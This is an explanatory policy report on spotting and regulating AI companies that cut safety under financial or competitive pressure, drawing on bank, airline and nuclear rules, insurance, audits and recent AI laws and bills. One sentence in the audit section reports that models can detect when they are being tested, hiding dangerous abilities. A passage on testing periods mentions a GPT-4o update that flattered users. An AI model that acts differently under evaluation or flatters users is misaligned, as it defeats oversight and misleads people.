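Debt due soon is the sign of pressure with the best evidence. Studies of the 2007–08 credit crisis linked such debt with workplace injuries and product recalls. A regulator could use this sign to notice an indebted publisher that might skip a trial to save money, but would never notice Google this way. Falling revenue is a poorer guide. Google lowered its standards for Bard because it feared losing customers in the future, while Chegg moved slowly as its sales collapsed.

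No study has linked pay for AI milestones to harm, and Tesla's robotaxi service opened before shareholders approved Elon Musk's pay plan. The terms of a bonus may matter more than whether a company offers one. A manager who earns a bonus for reaching a million users, and loses nothing after a serious accident, has a reason to launch early even at a company that is doing well.

Companies overruled or ignored warnings before several of the worst decisions in the AI cases, including those involving Bard, Meta's companion chatbots and Uber's fatal test drive. But nobody has counted how often managers overruled a warning and no harm followed. If companies overruled their reviewers in 100 launches and five went badly, an overruled warning would correctly predict trouble only 5% of the time. A rule requiring a named executive to sign and explain each decision to overrule a warning would at least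 let a regulator count them.

The evidence for the other signs of carelessness is thinner. No study has measured whether AI products that are tested for less time do more harm. Google published its safety document for Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks late, and nobody has traced an injury to the delay. Staff departures are especially hard to interpret. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that OpenAI fired three employees in October 2026. One of them said they were fired for putting safety before the company's short-term interests, but that is one side of a dispute. People also leave safety teams to join rivals, and a company that never hired a safety team would have no such departures to count.

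Google called Bard and Gemini 2.5 Pro experimental, and the Washington Post described its error-filled podcasts the same way. The word can also describe a real trial, such as the year volunteers spent testing Google's AI search summaries. A regulator can identify a real trial by asking how many people will use the product and whether they chose to test it.

### How many false alarms would there be?

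Suppose 20 of 200 companies that deploy AI are reckless. A warning sign flags 70% of the reckless companies and 20% of the others.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reckless | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Careful | 36 | 144 | 180 |
| Total | 50 | 150 | 200 |

Only 14 of the 50 flagged companies, or 28%, are reckless. A regulator that fined all 50 would punish 36 careful companies and miss six reckless ones. The sign is still useful for deciding where to send inspectors. They would find 14 reckless companies by inspecting the 50 flagged ones, compared with about five by inspecting 50 at random.

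Requiring a second sign with the same accuracy would reduce false alarms. If the two signs were independent, about 17 companies would show both, and ten of them would be reckless. But the regulator would then miss half of the reckless companies. Real signs are also unlikely to be independent, because a company cutting costs may both delay its safety reports and lose safety staff without its products becoming more dangerous.

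False alarms also become more common as recklessness becomes rarer. If only four of the 200 companies were reckless, the original sign would flag 42 companies, and about three of those would be reckless.

Nobody knows the true rates for any of the signs in the first table. A regulator could begin to estimate them by inspecting some companies at random as well as those it suspects. If it inspected only the companies it suspects, it would never find out how many reckless ones it had missed.

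### Automatic triggers for weak banks

After forbearance made the thrift failures much more expensive, Congress tried to limit regulators' freedom to wait. The 1991 banking law created prompt corrective action, a system that ties specific restrictions on a bank to its capital. Capital is the part of a bank's funding that absorbs losses before depositors or their insurer lose anything. Regulators measure it in several ways, the simplest of which compares it with the bank's total assets.

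| Category | Capital as a share of assets | Main consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 5% or more | None |
| Adequately capitalised | 4% to 5% | The bank needs permission to take brokered deposits |
| Undercapitalised | Below 4% | It must submit a recovery plan, limit its growth and stop paying dividends |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 3% | Regulators must take stronger steps, such as making it raise capital or replace managers |
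| Critically undercapitalised | 2% or less, on a stricter measure | Regulators must normally take it over within 90 days |

These restrictions block fast growth, brokered deposits and large dividends, the main ways thrifts had gambled or looted. They also take effect while the owners still have something to lose.

The results were mixed. The economists Raj Aggarwal and Kevin Jacques found in 2001 that banks had raised their capital in response to the law without taking on more credit risk to compensate. But the system did not prevent heavy losses in the next large wave of bank failures. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in 2011 that every bank that went through the process and then failed had cost the insurance fund money. As a share of assets, those losses were about as large as those at failed banks that had never gone through it.

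According to the audit office, the main problem was that a bank's capital falls late. A bank can make bad loans for years before it has to record the losses. Silicon Valley Bank still counted as well capitalised shortly before it collapsed in 2023, because its capital ratios left out most of the fall in the value of its bonds. The audit office recommended adding earlier signs, such as poor earnings or heavy exposure to one kind of loan.

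An AI regulator would have a harder problem than a bank regulator, because no single number measures how safe a company's products are. Capital would be a poor substitute, even if AI companies had to report it. The bank triggers are based on capital because a bank's weak finances directly endanger its depositors, whereas a shortage of capital at an AI company is at most an indirect sign of danger to users.

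### Weak airlines and nuclear plants

Aviation regulators use a company's finances mainly to decide how closely to watch it. A new American airline has to show that it could pay for three months of normal operation without any revenue. Once the airline is flying, the FAA advises inspectors to consider extra checks if it runs into financial trouble or lays off staff. An airline can therefore keep flying through bankruptcy while inspectors watch its maintenance and training more closely.

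Extra inspections help only if the regulator carries them out. In 2005, when several large airlines were losing money, the transportation department's inspector general found that the FAA had missed about a quarter of the planned inspections under its newer oversight system. Many of these were in areas the agency had already identified as risky. How much extra inspections reduce accidents is also unclear, because researchers rarely know which airlines received them.

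Nuclear regulation relies more on money set aside in advance. Unless it is a regulated utility, a company applying to run an American reactor must show that it can probably cover the first five years of operating costs. Every operator must save money to dismantle its plant, and the owner of a large reactor must carry $500 million of liability insurance. If an accident anywhere in the country costs more than that, the other owners may have to contribute more than $150 million for each of their reactors. An operator that files for bankruptcy must promptly tell the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

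Commercial pressure has not obviously made these plants less safe. After some states deregulated electricity, utilities sold about half of America's commercial reactors to companies that had to compete on price. The economist Catherine Hausman compared the sold reactors, before and after the sales, with reactors that had not changed hands, and found in 2014 that safety had improved slightly. One likely reason is that an unsafe reactor has to shut down, which costs its owner a lot of revenue. The commission also bases inspectors permanently at each plant, so owners can't easily hide a cut in maintenance.

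An AI deployer could likewise set money aside to pay staff to monitor its product, warn users and shut the product down safely if the company went bankrupt. This would help most with chatbots that people depend on, or with AI agents that would otherwise keep acting after their supervisors had lost their jobs.

### What authorities can see at AI companies

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. A California Legislature analysis lists its main duties. A developer must publish a transparency report before deploying a new frontier model, meaning one of the most capable AI models. Large developers must also publish a safety framework and follow it. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models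 internally.

SB 53 makes some of the signs of carelessness easier to see. A safety report as late as the one for Gemini 2.5 Pro would now risk a penalty. A large developer that materially changes its framework has to publish the new version within 30 days and justify the change, so it can't quietly weaken a promise. The law does less to expose overruled reviews or shorter tests, because companies write their own reports. The public will also see only part of what the state receives, because reports of serious incidents are exempt from California's public records law, according to the bill summary on Plural Policy.

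New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes its requirements for frameworks and transparency reports as identical to California's. Incident reports are due within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The act also creates an office inside the Department of Financial Services that can make further rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The department already supervises banks and insurers, so it has staff who can recognise a company in financial trouble.

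European officials have the most direct access. The AI Act requires the providers of the most capable models to test them, reduce any Europe-wide risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission's AI Office can demand documents, run its own evaluations and, if necessary, have a model restricted or withdrawn. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

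None of the three laws treats a company's financial condition as a reason to inspect it more closely. They use revenue as a measure of size. PYMNTS's *New York Joins California in Setting AI Regulation Benchmarks* (2026) reports that the RAISE Act's main duties begin above $500 million in annual revenue, the same level as in California. A company well above that level has the same duties even if it is about to default.

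A revenue threshold can also exempt very well-funded companies. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, a commentary on a federal draft from June 2026, points out that a large developer with no revenue could avoid full audits under that draft. Its example is Safe Superintelligence, the start-up founded by former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. SB 53 and the RAISE Act leave a similar gap.

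The rules leave a larger gap for ordinary deployers. The two state laws are about catastrophes, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. They would not have covered the Washington Post's podcasts or, very likely, Meta's romantic chatbots. Europe has separate rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and medical devices, but many everyday chatbots fall outside those too.

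In the United States, authorities can still use general consumer law. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had sent subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI, seeking documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, according to Axios, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. With subpoenas, the FTC can obtain internal messages that show whether managers overruled a warning. But it has to suspect a particular company first, and an investigation can take years.

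### What Congress might add

Members of Congress had proposed three major bills on frontier AI by early December 2026, but none had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Bill | Who would check the models | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
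| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Developers need approval before each release |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet government standards, and officials can limit how fast capabilities grow |

The SAFE AI Act most resembles nuclear inspection. Evaluators working inside a company could notice a shortened test in time to object. The sponsors' outline adds civil penalties and emergency powers to stop a dangerous model (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Hashim and colleagues think the bill's biggest weakness is that most of its measures would start only after 18 months.

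Under the FRONTIER Act as first introduced, an independent verifier would judge whether a developer's safety framework was good enough, and an independent auditor would check whether the developer followed it, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, which supports the bill. The auditor would be more likely to discover that managers had ignored a risk review. The July version of the bill includes fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). Such fines would matter to a struggling start-up, but probably much less to Meta, whose advertising revenue is forecast to average more than $600 million a day in 2026.

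The White House has acted faster than Congress. Its Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials set up in October, gave frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues.

An auditor that a company chooses and pays has a reason to please it. In a large experiment published in 2013, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a remedy with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The factories usually hired their own pollution auditors, who often reported that dirty plants met the standard. When the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their work, the reports became much more accurate and the factories polluted less. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other campaign groups have asked the Senate for compulsory, independent AI audits. The Gujarat experiment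 suggests that independence depends heavily on who chooses and pays the auditor.

Auditors also need reliable ways to measure safety. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of OpenAI's proposal for federal rules, warns that the proposed evaluations and audits depend on methods that do not exist yet. Bengio and colleagues add that models can increasingly detect when they are being tested, which makes dangerous abilities easier to miss. Auditors may therefore find it easier to establish whether a company ran its planned tests and acted on the results than whether a model is safe.

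Another bill deals with competition more directly. According to a summary from the Office of Sen. Adam Schiff (2026), it would let companies coordinate to delay or limit the release of high-risk models, provided they give written notice and their only purpose is to reduce AI security risks. A leader that fears being overtaken could then slow down together with its rivals. But companies might also use this permission to keep a competitor's product off the market, so someone would have to check their reasons.

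A company that decides to withdraw a product may also be unable to do so quickly. In July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill that would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). The requirement would remove one excuse for delay, though it would not make a threatened company more willing to stop.

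### Compulsory insurance

Insurance could make a company that can't pay for a disaster behave as if it could. In the earlier judgment-proof example, a company worth only 100 released a product early to gain 5, despite a 2% chance of harm costing 1,000. If the law makes the company insure against the full 1,000, an insurer that can see what it is doing will charge at least 20 to cover an early release and almost nothing if it waits. The extra premium is more than the 5 it would gain by releasing early, so the company waits.

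The result reverses if the insurer can't tell whether the company released early or waited, because it will then charge the same premium either way. An early release gains the company 5 at no extra cost, so even a company worth 5,000, which would have waited without insurance, now has a reason to release early. Economists call this moral hazard.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* describes insurers that have enforced safety codes, checked how their policyholders manage risk and paid for safety research. It also describes insurers that have charged too little in order to win business, or encouraged policyholders to tick boxes and hide information. According to the article, insurance is likely to work best for catastrophes that hurt people other than a company's own customers, because market pressure does little to discourage carelessness in those cases.

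For AI, the article recommends a narrow insurance requirement that covers only catastrophic risks at a few major developers. They would share one specialised insurer, ideally one they owned together, and could not insure themselves through a subsidiary. Each developer would then lose money if another caused a disaster, which would give rivals a reason to check one another's safety. Cristian Trout, who wrote the article, works for a company that underwrites AI risks, though the company did not fund the research.

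Such a narrow requirement would miss most of the companies for which the evidence on financial distress is strongest, such as an indebted publisher with a new chatbot. Extending it to them would be harder to justify, because insurers would have to inspect thousands of small deployers and the harms are often too hard to trace for anyone to make a claim.

### Protecting whistleblowers

Employees are often the only people who know that a manager has overruled a review. In a 2010 study of large American corporate frauds, Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales found that employees had exposed 17% of the cases, auditors 10% and the Securities and Exchange Commission 7%. Of the employees whose names became public, 82% said that they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their duties changed significantly as a result.

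SB 53 protects employees who warn their employer or a regulator about dangers from catastrophic risks or about violations of the law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan explained that the June federal draft would have set a similar standard nationwide. The focus on catastrophe would probably have excluded the Google employees who warned that Bard gave dangerous diving advice, because no single answer was likely to injure 50 people.

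Wider whistleblower protection would cost little and would apply equally to threatened and secure companies. Its main drawback is that some warnings will be wrong or come from people with a grievance, so a regulator needs enough staff to check them. Legal protection also can't remove every reason to keep quiet, because an employee with valuable shares in a start-up may lose more from a delayed launch than from being dismissed.

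### Minimum testing periods

A law could require, for example, 30 days of testing before any major release. No company could then gain an advantage over its rivals by testing for less time. In a close race, even companies that would prefer to test for longer might welcome such a rule.

However, a company could leave the model untouched for the first three weeks of a month-long delay and run its tests in the last week. A fixed delay would also hold up safety fixes. OpenAI, for example, would have had to wait a month to correct the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users.

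Limits on the size of a release may work better, because some problems appear only in real use. Suppose a new chatbot seriously harms one user in a million each week. If a company releases it to a billion people at once, about 1,000 are harmed in the first week. If the company starts with 1% of them, about ten are harmed, which may be enough for it to notice the fault before expanding. A limit helps only if the company looks for harm during the trial and is willing to stop.

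### Could closer scrutiny push a weak company into failure?

News that a regulator is worried about a company can frighten its lenders and customers, and a company already short of money can least afford an inspection. The scrutiny might then cause a company to fail even if its products were safe. American bank supervisors reduce this danger by keeping their ratings of individual banks confidential. An AI regulator could likewise keep its list of companies to inspect confidential but publish any serious faults it found, since users need to know about them.

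Regulators could also pay for the safety tests. If companies cut safety because they lack money, public funding would address that cause without adding to their debts. It would do little about a rich company that cut its tests to save time.

Helping a weak company to survive is riskier, as the thrifts showed. Sharma (2022), in *Government Assistance and Moral Hazard*, explains that, in theory, rescues can make owners more careful if they go only to companies hurt by a general downturn, because the owners can expect to keep their future profits. In practice, the thrifts' insurance fund often helped institutions regardless of what had caused their problems. Sharma estimates that if assistance had remained available after 1989, shareholder-owned thrifts would have lent another $2.14 billion and held $4.5 billion less in securities. A regulator could therefore help a struggling AI deployer with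 testing, but it should be much more reluctant to lower the safety standard.

### Why not look only at conduct?

Some critics would have regulators ignore companies' finances, and most of the evidence supports them on penalties. A company's debts don't injure anyone, many distressed companies become more careful, and Google and Meta would have passed any financial test. The proposals in Congress already take this approach. For example, the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* reports that under the June draft, an attorney general could go to court if a verifier found a product too dangerous to release.

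Finances may still help regulators decide which companies to inspect first. A regulator with ten inspectors and thousands of deployers can't examine everyone's conduct, and accounts take very little time to read. Inspectors could reasonably choose among small deployers by looking at debt due soon, if they also visited some companies at random. Looking at debt would add very little for the largest developers, which are few enough to inspect regularly.

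A regulator could adopt graded steps like those in the bank rules known as prompt corrective action, but have a company's conduct trigger them. A late safety report might lead to a formal request for an explanation, and a second late report to an outside audit. A company that released a product against its reviewers' advice without recording why might have to limit the number of users until an auditor had reviewed the evidence. Companies would know the consequences in advance, and officials would find it harder to keep postponing action. Like the bank rules, though, the scheme could miss a growing problem, since a company could file every report on time while its testing got worse.
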